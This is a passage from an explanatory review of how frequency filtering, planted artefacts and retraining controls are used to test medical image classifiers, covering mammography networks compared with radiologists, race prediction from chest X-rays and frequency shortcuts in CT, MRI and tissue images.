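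The preprint also proposed that networks rely on the borders of soft tissue lesions, while radiologists rely on their bright interiors. Dense breast tissue often hides borders, so such networks might fail on patients with denser breasts. The study did not test this idea. Radiologists also use borders as a standard sign of whether a mass is benign or malignant. As *MammoClean* (2025) explains, a benign mass tends to be round or oval with a well-defined margin, while a malignant one often has an irregular shape and a spiculated (spiky) or indistinct margin.

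### How pooling hides the difference

When Makino and colleagues combined the two lesion types, radiologists and networks appeared about equally robust to the filter. They describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. An invented example with equal numbers of each lesion shows how it can happen:

| Change in separability | Radiologists | Networks |
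|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Soft tissue lesions | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Both together, on average | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The pooled figures are identical, although the radiologists lost twice as much as the networks on microcalcifications and nothing on soft tissue lesions. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of cases. If a second hospital had three soft tissue lesions for every microcalcification, the radiologists' average would be −0.075 and the networks' would still be −0.15. The radiologists would then seem more robust, even though neither group's performance on either type of lesion had changed.

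A researcher should therefore decide on the subgroups before running the test and record the lesion type of every positive case. But splitting the data makes each group smaller. The NYU team had too few malignant cases to analyse masses, asymmetries and distortions separately, so it combined them, which could hide differences among the three.

### Filtering inside and outside the suspicious regions

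To locate the fine detail that the networks used, Makino and colleagues asked seven radiologists to read 120 unfiltered exams, which included every cancer. For each breast they called malignant, the radiologists marked the most suspicious areas in each image with up to three boxes of about 250 × 250 pixels. The team then blurred only the boxes, only the area outside them, or the whole image, and tested networks trained on unfiltered images on each version.

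For microcalcifications, mild blurring inside the boxes had about the same effect as mild blurring of the whole image, so the networks seemed to get their finest detail from the areas the radiologists had marked. Stronger blurring inside the boxes did not reduce separability any further, but stronger blurring outside them did.

For soft tissue lesions, blurring outside the boxes did about as much harm as blurring the whole image, and blurring inside them did less. The study concludes that the fine detail the networks use for these lesions is mostly outside the areas that radiologists find suspicious, and may be scattered across the breast.

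This conclusion needs two more controls. The first is to blur random boxes of the same size elsewhere in the breast. Three marked boxes cover less than 4% of a 2,000 × 2,500 pixel image, so blurring outside them changes far more of the image than blurring inside them. Random boxes would give a fairer comparison. The second control is retraining, which the region experiment did not include. Retraining had removed most of the soft tissue loss when the whole image was blurred, so the loss from blurring outside the boxes may also come mainly from distribution shift.

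The result also fits poorly with the idea that networks depend mainly on the lesion's border. If they did, blurring inside the box should usually do the most harm, because the box is 25 mm wide (with 0.1 mm pixels) and so includes the border of many masses, though not the largest.

### How far the comparison with radiologists holds

Makino and colleagues took several steps to make the comparison fair. They compared each group with its own performance on unfiltered images, so they didn't need to treat a radiologist's yes or no as equivalent to a network's score. The radiologists could use their own equipment and techniques, and the two network designs imitated how radiologists zoom in and compare views.

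Networks can train on thousands of blurred mammograms, but it is impractical to retrain radiologists this way, so the images remain unfamiliar to them. The team chose a Gaussian filter because it leaves no visible ripples, and they checked their conclusions against networks trained with and without blurred images. Unfamiliarity could still explain part of the radiologists' drop in performance on microcalcifications. It is less likely to explain their stable performance on soft tissue, since unfamiliar images would be more likely to hurt than to help.

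The radiologists may also not have noticed the mildest filters. The paper cites work in which radiologists could see simulated blur from 0.4 mm of movement, and the paper's conclusions hold without the three cut-offs below 0.4 mm. But the cut-offs are wavelengths, which can't be compared directly with a distance moved. A steady movement of 0.4 mm spreads each point with a standard deviation of about 0.12 mm, which corresponds to a Gaussian cut-off of about 0.7 mm. Some filters just above 0.4 mm may therefore have been invisible too. The strongest filters, where the networks did worst, had cut-offs well above both 0.4 mm and 0.7 mm.

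The finding that filtering doesn't affect radiologists on soft tissue rests on about 33 readings per severity. With so few readings, and a prior that pulls small effects towards zero, the analysis could have missed an effect. But the same method detected an effect on the radiologists' reading of microcalcifications with no more cases, so it should also have detected an effect of similar size on soft tissue.

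Mammograms can also blur in practice when the patient or the paddle that compresses the breast moves, according to *Technical feasibility of automated blur detection in digital mammography* (2024). The paper cites a study of simulated motion blur in which readers' agreement on whether an image was blurred had a mean kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Radiologists may therefore miss blur that affects a classifier. Makino and colleagues expect robustness to Gaussian filtering to carry over to motion blur, but they didn't test this.

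#### Radiologists with half a second to look

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the soft tissue result. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed nine radiologists 120 pairs of mammograms for half a second each. Half the pairs were from women with cancer, with subtle masses and distortions and no calcifications. The outcome was *d*′, which measures how well ratings separate two groups and is 0 for guessing. *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* reports that *d*′ was 1.06 for unfiltered images, 0.26 after low-pass filtering and 0.96 after high-pass filtering. Under the usual assumption of bell-shaped distributions, these values correspond to AUCs of about 0.77, 0.57 and 0.75.

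Radiologists in this experiment lost most of their performance when the fine detail was removed, while the NYU radiologists lost almost nothing on similar lesions. Both results can be right because the conditions differed. The radiologists in this experiment saw each image for half a second, which was too short to search it, and they did no better than chance at pointing to the lesion. The filter was also stronger, removing everything above 2 cycles per degree, which is a wavelength of 5 mm on a screen 57 cm away. This probably corresponded to more than 5 mm on the breast, because the images had been shrunk to fit the screen, and so exceeded the most severe NYU filter. The NYU finding therefore applies to radiologists who can take their time, with blur up to 4 mm.

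*Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* followed up by testing 34 radiologists with four high-pass filters. After filtering, the researchers raised the brightness and evened out the contrast. Average *d*′ was 0.69 without a filter, and 0.94, 0.39, 0.67 and 0.28 with cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 cycles per degree. The filters at 0.5 and 1.5 improved detection in mammograms taken up to three years before a cancer became visible. Performance was oddly worse at 1 than at 1.5, even though the 1.5 filter removes everything the 1 filter does. The study suggests that the band between 1 and 1.5 cycles per degree contains noise as well as signal. But only 13 to 21 radiologists saw each filter, so another experiment should confirm the pattern before anyone relies on it.

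### Shortcut or useful context

If the NYU networks do use fine detail outside the marked boxes, that detail could be a shortcut, such as the noise pattern of a scanner that happened to be used on more cancer patients. It could also be a real change in the surrounding tissue that radiologists don't usually mark.

The second possibility has some support from human readers. Evans and colleagues also showed radiologists patches covering about an eighth of the breast. Patches without the lesion, taken from the breast with cancer or the opposite one, looked slightly more abnormal than patches from healthy women. Radiologists distinguished the two groups with a *d*′ of 0.33 to 0.40, an AUC of about 0.6. Other radiologists' ratings of tissue density did not separate the patches, so density is an unlikely explanation. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information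 captured by humans* (2021) describes the hypothesis that this signal comes from changes in texture across the breasts of women at higher risk.

However, there is little sign that the NYU networks use this general signal. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (2023) tested a related NYU network on mammograms with the signal but no visible cancer. The network's scores for these mammograms overlapped with its scores for normal ones more than its scores for visible cancers did. The network may still detect a weak version of the signal, but this result is poor support for the idea that the signal drives the soft tissue results.

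A masking experiment like the one proposed for skin lesions could help decide. If a network trained with the lesions covered still detected cancer at other hospitals, the surrounding tissue would probably contain a real sign of cancer. If it worked only at NYU, the network would more likely be using a shortcut.

### Later work on mammograms

No other group seems to have repeated the comparison with radiologists. Makino and colleagues released their code and all the predictions, so others can refit the statistical model. But the NYU images are private, and without them other researchers can't check the labels, draw new boxes or add cases. All the patients came from one institution, so the results could depend on its scanners, image processing or patients.

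Later studies suggest that this limit matters. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to grade breast density on images from one scanner model, then tested them on images from three others. Tests with Gaussian blur and changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness had suggested almost no loss of performance, but the AUC fell on the other scanners by amounts that varied between them.

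Their alternative uses a generative model to redraw each mammogram as if another scanner had taken it. For the Clearview CSm scanner, this method predicted the change in AUC with an average error of 0.003, compared with 0.018 for blur. The improvement was small for the Senograph 2000D (0.031 against 0.039), and blur was slightly more accurate for the Lorad Selenia (0.004 against 0.007). The generative model also needs training images from the target scanner. The blur result shows that a classifier that tolerates blur may not tolerate a new scanner, but it is weak evidence about detecting microcalcifications because breast density is a broad property of the image.

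*Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 large pretrained networks on 15 mammogram collections from 12 countries or regions. The study kept each network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output, using one source collection per task. On outside collections, the average AUC fell by 0.092 for both breast density and BI-RADS category. For cancer, the best network averaged 0.718 on outside data. Even the leading networks did much better on some collections than on others.

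The benchmark can't show whether the NYU findings on fine detail hold elsewhere, because Nguyen and colleagues resized every image to 1024 × 768 pixels and didn't separate the cancers by lesion type. If the longer side covers 240 mm, the shortest wavelength left after resizing is 0.47 mm. The three mildest NYU filters, with cut-offs of 0.17, 0.2 and 0.33 mm, would change these images very little, and the smallest microcalcifications would already be faint before filtering.

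## Searching for hidden information: race in chest X-rays

Filters can also help find where in an image a piece of information lies. Researchers train new classifiers to predict that information from filtered images and see which frequencies are unnecessary. In the best-known example, Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can predict a patient's race from an X-ray. They then tried to locate the signal by filtering out frequencies, lowering the resolution and removing whole regions.

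### Predicting race from an image

The study used patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a genetic one. They trained ordinary CNNs on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory University to tell Asian, Black and White patients apart. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. In tests with only Black and White patients, the AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms.

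Radiologists are not known to be able to identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three radiologists to judge race from 480 chest X-rays, and they did only slightly better than chance. None had practised the task, so training might improve their results.

Gichoya and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the list of a patient's diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Capping the brightest pixels, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.96 on MIMIC-CXR, although some bone may have remained visible. Differences in disease distribution were less clearly ruled out, because the AUC fell to 0.75 after training on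 data with an equal distribution of diseases. Equalising usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain part of that fall.

### What survived the filters

The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), gives the full filter results. The team filtered MIMIC-CXR images with sharp-edged circular masks, then trained and tested a DenseNet-121 CNN on images filtered the same way. As in any retraining control, the results show what information is available in the images, not what a diagnostic classifier uses.

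With a low-pass filter, performance fell markedly only when the mask's diameter was down to about 10, which left a heavily blurred image. With a high-pass filter, it stayed high up to a diameter of 100, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The band-pass and notch results give the AUC for recognising White patients:

| Band (mask diameters) | Only this band kept | Only this band removed |
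|---|---|---|
| 10–25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25–50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50–75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75–100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100–125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125–150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 10–150 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Five of the six narrow bands each gave an AUC of at least 0.84 on their own, and removing any one of the six made almost no difference.

These diameters may actually be radii. A caption in the preprint describes them that way, and the last narrow band supports that reading. If the team filtered images at the network's input size of 224 pixels, horizontal and vertical stripes could not exceed 112 cycles. A ring between radii of 125 and 150 would then contain only the corners of the spectrum, which would explain its low AUC. If the values are radii, the low-pass cut-off of 10 would correspond to 40 mm on a field 400 mm wide, the longer of the two wavelengths given earlier, and high-pass performance would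 have held even with everything coarser than 4 mm removed.

Lower resolution had a similar effect to low-pass filtering. Networks trained on images at least 160 pixels wide had AUCs of 0.95 or more. At 32 pixels the AUC was 0.78 to 0.79, and at 4 pixels, where the whole X-ray is sixteen grey squares, it was still 0.63 to 0.66.

The signal was also spread across the image. The team divided each image into nine squares, blacked out one and trained a new network. The AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing, so no single marker or body part can fully explain the result. They also trained networks on one square alone, enlarged to full size. The AUCs were 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row, 0.81 to 0.82 for the middle row, and 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75 for the bottom row. Gichoya and colleagues describe one ninth of the image as almost as good as the whole in most cases, but that fits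 only the top row.

The noise and blur results are not comparable with these, because the team changed only the test images. The published paper gives AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 with noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blur, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 on clean images. The table in the preprint's supplement has lower figures, 0.64 to 0.72 with noise and 0.59 to 0.64 with blur. Both sets of figures are only a lower limit on the information that remained. The noise was also severe, with a variance of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of about 0.32, nearly a third of the range from black to white.

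### One signal or many

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that features relevant to race are present throughout the frequency spectrum and could be impossible to remove from medical images. The first claim is true in that a network can predict race from almost any band, but this doesn't show that each band contains a different clue.

The band-pass table allows a rough check. If two bands held independent evidence, and the scores in each group followed a bell curve, their separations *d*′ would combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

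$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}), \qquad d'_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{d_1'^2 + d_2'^2}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The bands 10–25 and 25–50 each gave an AUC of 0.86, or a *d*′ of 1.53. If their evidence were independent, together they should reach a *d*′ of 2.16, or an AUC of 0.94, but the network trained on both reached 0.90. For all six bands, the same calculation predicts an AUC of 0.99, but the result was 0.91. Some of that larger gap may reflect the limits of the network, which reached only 0.94 on unfiltered images. Even so, the bands seem to contain much of the same evidence.

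A single cause, such as a difference in contrast between two groups of patients, could produce this pattern. Raising an image's contrast by 10% makes every Fourier coefficient 10% larger, so the difference would appear in every frequency band and every square of the image. Removing one band or one square would then barely reduce the classifier's performance, as the team found. Rescaling each filtered image to the same contrast would remove this clue, but a difference in the shape of the brightness curve could still affect many frequencies. Sharp edges, such as the outline of the body, also contribute to every band.

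The high-pass filter can't add information about race, since it treats every image alike. But it may preserve more than fine detail, because a network can work out the broad layout of the chest from where that detail is strong. Clipping negative values after filtering would make this easier, because it turns some of the fine detail back into broad shading. The supplement describes no step between the inverse transform and training, so it is unclear how negative values were handled. The high-pass result therefore shows that race can be predicted from the filtered image, but not that the network relies on fine texture in the tissue.

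The tests also covered only part of the spectrum in the original files. At 224 pixels across 400 mm, the shortest horizontal or vertical wavelength an image can represent is 3.6 mm. The largest images in the resolution test were 512 pixels across, which lowered this limit to 1.6 mm, but the AUC was only slightly higher than at 160 pixels.

### Acquisition settings as an explanation

The clue could come from how staff take and process the X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues considered this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their networks could still identify race at other hospitals and when trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment. They also assumed that the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert hospitals imaged patients in the same way regardless of race. But staff can use different settings on the same machine, and differences in practice can follow the same pattern at several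 hospitals, as DeGrave and colleagues found with patient positioning.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) examined whether the way an X-ray is taken affects AI recognition of race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites that work as evidence that technical settings such as view position are major contributors to race recognition. The beam usually enters through the back when a patient is standing and through the front when a patient is in bed. If one group has X-rays in bed more often, a network can use the view to help predict race.

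View position alone couldn't produce an AUC near 0.97, though. For a feature with only two values, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the groups in how common one value is. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other were X-rayed in bed, view position would give an AUC of 0.60. Reaching 0.97 would require a difference of 94 percentage points. A combination of several settings could do better, with or without differences in anatomy.

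Brightness is another candidate. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded the structure of 298,827 X-rays and kept only the percentage of pixels at each grey level, which is the same information that pixel shuffling preserves. Decision trees trained on these percentages predicted race with an AUC of 0.77. Simple averages of tissue brightness had given 0.50 in the earlier study, so the useful information must lie in the finer shape of the histogram. The result doesn't identify the cause, because that shape depends on exposure, tube voltage and processing software as well as body size and tissue.

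Filtering can't separate these explanations. A more direct test would be to match patients of different races on view position, exposure, tube voltage and software, and then train networks on the matched images. If their AUC were much lower than that of networks trained on the same number of unmatched images, this would suggest that differences in these settings help networks predict race.

### Encoding race and using it

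A diagnostic network can encode race in its internal values without using it in its diagnoses. Banerjee and colleagues tested for encoding by training a network to detect disease, freezing its feature-extracting layers and training a new last layer to predict race. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. They inferred that such networks are likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

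Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why the inference fails. They ran the same test on CheXpert with four sets of frozen layers:

| Frozen layers | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
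| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Untrained, random weights | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The ImageNet network wasn't trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, yet race could be predicted from its features about as well as from those of the disease detectors. Since the test can succeed with general-purpose features, success isn't evidence that a detector uses race, though failure would be evidence that it doesn't.

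Glocker and colleagues also looked for effects on the diagnoses. When the threshold was set so that the network wrongly cleared 20% of ill CheXpert patients overall, it wrongly cleared 23% of ill Black patients. The difference disappeared when they resampled the test set to give the racial groups similar ages and rates of disease. But the network still detected only 72% of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients, compared with 78% in White patients. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but could not rule this out.

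How strongly features encode race also depends on the network and the data. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports larger differences between racial groups in the features of a general-purpose X-ray network than in those of a network trained on CheXpert. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays, one per patient, and found that a disease detector's features predicted race with an AUC of just 0.64 on MIMIC-CXR. Their study differed from earlier ones in several ways, including the racial groups covered, so view position may not be the reason for the low AUC. Cropping the images to a rectangle around the lungs lowered the race AUC on CheXpert from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis, but did not change the race AUC on MIMIC-CXR.

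Removing race from the features tests more directly whether a classifier uses it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, subtracted the part of each feature that a linear formula could predict from race, then retrained the diagnostic layer. Before the subtraction, the features distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83, averaged over six networks. Removing race lowered the diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Removing heart failure lowered it by 0.018, even though the features encoded heart failure less strongly. The subtraction did not remove all information about race, since a small neural network could still recover it with an AUC of 0.91. The result therefore applies to simple diagnostic layers on frozen features, and a fully trained network could behave differently.

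*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied fully trained networks and reached the opposite conclusion. Networks that encoded race more strongly also differed more between Black and White patients in how often they missed fluid around the lungs (correlation 0.71). The researchers take this to confirm that the networks use demographic shortcuts. Brown and colleagues base their shortcut test on the same kind of correlation. But such a correlation could also arise if some training settings increase both the encoding of race and the difference in errors.

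The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured the loss of AUC, while the other study measured missed cases at a fixed threshold. A network could use race to shift one racial group's scores up or down, which would change who falls below the threshold while leaving the AUC almost the same.

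## Testing for shortcuts tied to a frequency band

Networks could predict race from almost any frequency band, but many unwanted cues occupy a narrower range. One scanner may sharpen its images while another smooths them, and both operations mainly change fine detail. If a hospital sends most of its cancer patients to the scanner that sharpens, a classifier can learn to recognise the sharpening instead of the cancer. This would be a frequency shortcut, a shortcut carried by a limited set of spatial frequencies. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that diagnostic classifiers can exploit the site where a chest X-ray was taken and the manufacturer of an MRI scanner.

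Filtering can show that a classifier relies on a frequency band, but confirming that this is a shortcut also requires knowing how the imaging equipment affects the images and testing on data in which the suspected cue is no longer correlated with the diagnosis.

### Searching for frequency shortcuts in photographs

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues searched for frequency shortcuts in networks trained on ten ImageNet categories. For each category, they removed one frequency at a time from its images and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most, then filtered every test image, whatever its category, to leave only those frequencies.

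| Network | Category | Recognised, full images | Recognised, 5% of frequencies | Other images given this label, 5% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet18 | Golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 0.4% |
| ResNet18 trained on restyled images | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |

Wang and colleagues identify a shortcut when both of the last two columns are high. The network can recognise most zebras from the zebra frequencies alone, but these frequencies also make it label some other animals and vehicles as zebras. This shortcut is a texture. The Siamese cat shortcut, which appeared after training on images with altered textures, is a shape.

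A network may also have a default answer for any badly damaged image, which would produce the same pattern. Keeping a random 5% of the frequencies is a useful control. If the network also calls those images Siamese cats, the selected frequencies are not special. This control matters even more for a medical classifier with only two possible answers.

Shortcuts can lie at low or high frequencies. To test this, the group generated small artificial images in four categories, one of which contained frequencies from a single band. They made four versions of the dataset, with that band ranging from the lowest quarter of the spectrum to the highest. The networks learned the single-band category first in every version. The order of learning depended on how clearly the band set the category apart rather than on where the band lay, so a search for shortcuts in medical images should cover the whole spectrum.

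#### A faster search

Removing one frequency at a time can miss a shortcut that spans several frequencies, because if ten of them carry the same cue, deleting any one hardly affects the loss. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore tested combinations. They divided the spectrum into large squares and measured the loss with only 60% of the squares kept, for many random selections. They then repeated the search with smaller squares inside the best selections. After six rounds, about 5% of the spectrum remained, since 0.6⁶ is 0.047.

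This search took 220 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for the older method. On the ten-category set, it found small sets of frequencies that were enough to recognise at least 60% of the images in six categories. The older method found such sets in two.

However, the new search decides whether a category has a shortcut based only on how many of its own images the network still recognises from the selected frequencies. This shows that those frequencies are enough for recognition, but they may also be a legitimate feature to use. The strongest "shortcut" in one network was for window screens, which it recognised 94% of the time from the selected frequencies and 66% of the time from full images. A window screen is a fine mesh, so a regular pattern at a few frequencies is a reasonable way to recognise one. Similarly, a classifier that relies on the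 frequencies of microcalcifications may be using the correct sign of cancer.

New test data may not expose a shortcut either. Networks generally did better on categories with shortcuts than on others when tested on new or damaged photographs, because these kept most of the original texture. They did worse on the shortcut categories when tested on cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions, which changed the texture. An external medical test can also miss a shortcut if the second hospital uses similar equipment in a similar way.

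### The planted-shortcut test

With real images, researchers rarely know in advance whether a shortcut exists. In a planted-shortcut test, they create one, so they know the correct answer:

1. Choose an artefact that doesn't change the diagnosis, such as faint noise.
2. Add it to a set share of the positive training images and to none of the negative ones.
3. Train the classifier.
4. Test it on images with the same link, and again on images where only the negatives have the artefact.

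A classifier that ignores the artefact will have about the same AUC on both test sets. One that uses it will look better on the first set and worse on the reversed set, where the AUC can fall well below 0.5. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the disease raises the score by *d*′, the artefact raises it by *s*, and every positive image has the artefact in the first test set, then

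$$\text{AUC}_{\text{same}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'+s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{reversed}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'-s}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier with an AUC of 0.90 on clean images has a *d*′ of 1.81. If the artefact raises its scores by the same amount, its AUC is 0.995 with the original link and 0.50 with the link reversed. A reversed AUC of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the classifier has learned nothing about the disease. It means that the artefact has as much influence on the score as the disease does.

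#### Noise in lung CT and denoising in knee MRI

Lu and colleagues used this test to compare two starting points for medical classifiers. Hospitals often have few labelled images, so developers usually take a network already trained on a large collection and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the medical task. The group pretrained a ResNet-50 on either ImageNet photographs or RadImageNet, a collection of about a million medical images, mainly CT, MRI and ultrasound.

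Classifiers were fine-tuned to tell malignant from benign findings in lung CT and injured from healthy ligaments in knee MRI. In CT, the planted artefact was photon noise, added to the scanner's measurements before reconstruction. In MRI, it was non-local means denoising, which replaces each pixel with an average of pixels that have similar surroundings. Noise and denoising vary in practice because scanners adjust the dose and software smooths some images more than others.

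ImageNet and RadImageNet pretraining gave similar AUCs when the test images had the same link as the training images. When the link was reversed, the ImageNet networks did much worse than the RadImageNet ones. Networks trained from scratch varied widely between training runs.

The paper plots these AUCs without stating their values, but an earlier study by the same group gives figures for a similar test. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applied either a small tag or denoising to lung CT images. The table shows how the reversed AUC changed as the share of positive training images with the artefact increased. The last column converts the fall in AUC into standard deviations of the score, using the bell-curve formula.

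| Artefact | Pretraining | AUC at the start | AUC at the end | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.02 | 4.3 |
| Tag | RadImageNet | 0.84 | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| Denoising | ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.01 | 4.0 |
| Denoising | RadImageNet | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

The network's AUC was 0.01, meaning it ranked almost every denoised healthy image above almost every diseased one. Medical pretraining reduced the effect of denoising by about three quarters on this scale, but protected much less against the tag. Some of each shift may also have occurred because the network learned less about the disease when the artefact was easier to learn.

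At the start, none of the training images had the artefact, but the negative test images did. The ImageNet network's lower starting AUC for denoising therefore suggests that its scores already responded to denoising before anyone had linked denoising to the label. A planted-shortcut test needs this baseline, with no artefact in the training images, because otherwise researchers may mistake an ordinary lack of robustness for a learned shortcut.

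#### Limits of the planted test

The two CT and MRI tasks in the study by Lu and colleagues had only 375 training images each, and the CT images came from 198 scanning sessions. The test sets were larger, with 1,033 CT and 871 MRI images. With so few training images, a network has little chance to learn the disease and is probably more likely to rely on an easy artefact. The results are good evidence about small datasets, which are common in medicine, but the gap between the two kinds of pretraining could differ with 50,000 training images.

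None of the negative training images had the artefact, so every image with the artefact was also positive, even if only 10% of the positives had it. Real scanners image both sick and healthy patients, so a more realistic test would plant the artefact in, say, 70% of the positives and 30% of the negatives.

The size of the artefact also matters. When Juodelyte and colleagues added noise to both groups and varied only its strength, the reversed AUC fell less than when only one group had noise. Medical pretraining did not clearly protect against noise in chest X-rays, possibly because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. When they used patients' sex as the shortcut instead of an artefact, the AUC gap between the two kinds of pretraining was 0.12 smaller on average but still statistically significant.

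A classifier can also seem resistant to a planted shortcut because it has learned almost nothing. On chest X-rays, networks trained from scratch had a steady reversed AUC, but they tended to classify every image as negative, the more common label in that dataset. On the balanced CT dataset, they were about as vulnerable as the networks pretrained on ImageNet. A report on a planted-shortcut test should therefore include the classifier's performance on clean images.

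The denoising filter in the same study shows why the software needs checking. The paper gives a cut-off of 500 from the centre of the spectrum and lists the CT images as 362 pixels wide. An image of that width has no frequencies beyond 181 horizontally or 256 diagonally, so the filter would have left it unchanged. Either the CT test used a different cut-off or scale, or the networks detected another trace of the processing, such as rounding. Passing the unaltered images through the same software rules out the second possibility.

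### Whether pretraining makes some frequencies easier to learn

To explain the difference between the two kinds of pretraining, Lu and colleagues computed the spectrum of the loss gradient, which shows the frequencies where small changes affect a network most. The ImageNet network was most sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and the RadImageNet network to low ones. Fine-tuning moved the peaks towards higher frequencies but left the overall shapes of the spectra similar.

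They also measured the spectrum of each artefact by subtracting the original image from the altered one. The noise and the denoising both mainly changed middle to high frequencies, so they overlapped more with the ImageNet network's gradient. The paper doesn't quantify the overlap. The peaks that max-pooling creates in gradient spectra can't easily explain the difference, because both networks had the same design.

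An overlap alone could be a coincidence, so the group edited the pretraining images to change which frequencies the networks responded to:

| Pretraining images | Edit | Response to high frequencies | Resistance to the planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | Gave every frequency equal strength, then restored the mean and contrast | Rose | Fell |
| ImageNet | Removed fine detail and merged the categories into three | Fell | Rose to about the level of RadImageNet or higher |

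Changing the pretraining in opposite directions produced opposite results, which is much better evidence than the original comparison. Medical pretraining is also not protective in itself, since the edited RadImageNet lost its advantage.

The ImageNet edit changed the labels as well as the photographs, though. Filtering removed the visible differences between many of the 1,000 categories, so the group merged the categories into living things, artefacts and everything else. A network trained on three broad categories may learn different features even from sharp photographs. Pretraining another network on unfiltered photographs with the same three categories would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of merging the categories.

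A network whose pretraining makes it respond weakly to fine detail may resist a shortcut in the noise but also miss real signs of disease at the same frequencies. Lung nodules and knee ligaments are fairly large, but microcalcifications are small, so a developer would have to test whether the safer pretraining lowers their detection rate.

### Low-frequency shortcuts in tissue images

Şirin and colleagues found the opposite problem, a heavy reliance on very low frequencies. They studied images in which repeated fine patterns matter more than an object's outline, including images of bowel tissue, fabric and ground surfaces. They define a low-frequency shortcut as a case where the network depends mostly on a few of the lowest-frequency components, and removing those components from both training and test images raises accuracy.

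The second condition requires more than the usual evidence that a network relies on a frequency band. On satellite and galaxy images, networks also depended heavily on low frequencies, but removing them lowered accuracy by only about 1%, so the group doesn't call this a shortcut.

Across all the subjects studied, removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10% on familiar kinds of images and up to 40% on damaged ones. Neither figure is for tissue images. Those came from the colorectal part of the SPIDER collection, which has about 77,000 images in 14 categories. On them, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch rose from 0.84 to 0.88.

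The group used the validation images to choose how many components to remove, and the main results use the same images, which slightly favours the method. They report similar patterns on separate test images. A more detailed table for ViT-Small, a vision transformer, avoids most of this problem because it shows every step for six training settings. Removing only the lowest component raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points.

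Şirin and colleagues attribute the gain to how networks learn. A simple feature that correlates with the label produces large, consistent updates early in training. Once the network can classify many images with that feature, it is under less pressure to learn finer patterns, even if those would give better answers. Removing the simple feature makes the network learn the finer patterns.

#### Shortcut removal or stain correction

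A more ordinary explanation is variation in staining and scanning. Pathologists stain tissue to make its parts visible, usually with haematoxylin, which turns nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns much of the rest pink. Laboratories use different recipes and scanners, so the same tissue can look darker or pinker from one laboratory than from another. Removing the lowest-frequency component subtracts each image's average red, green and blue values, which evens out some of these differences.

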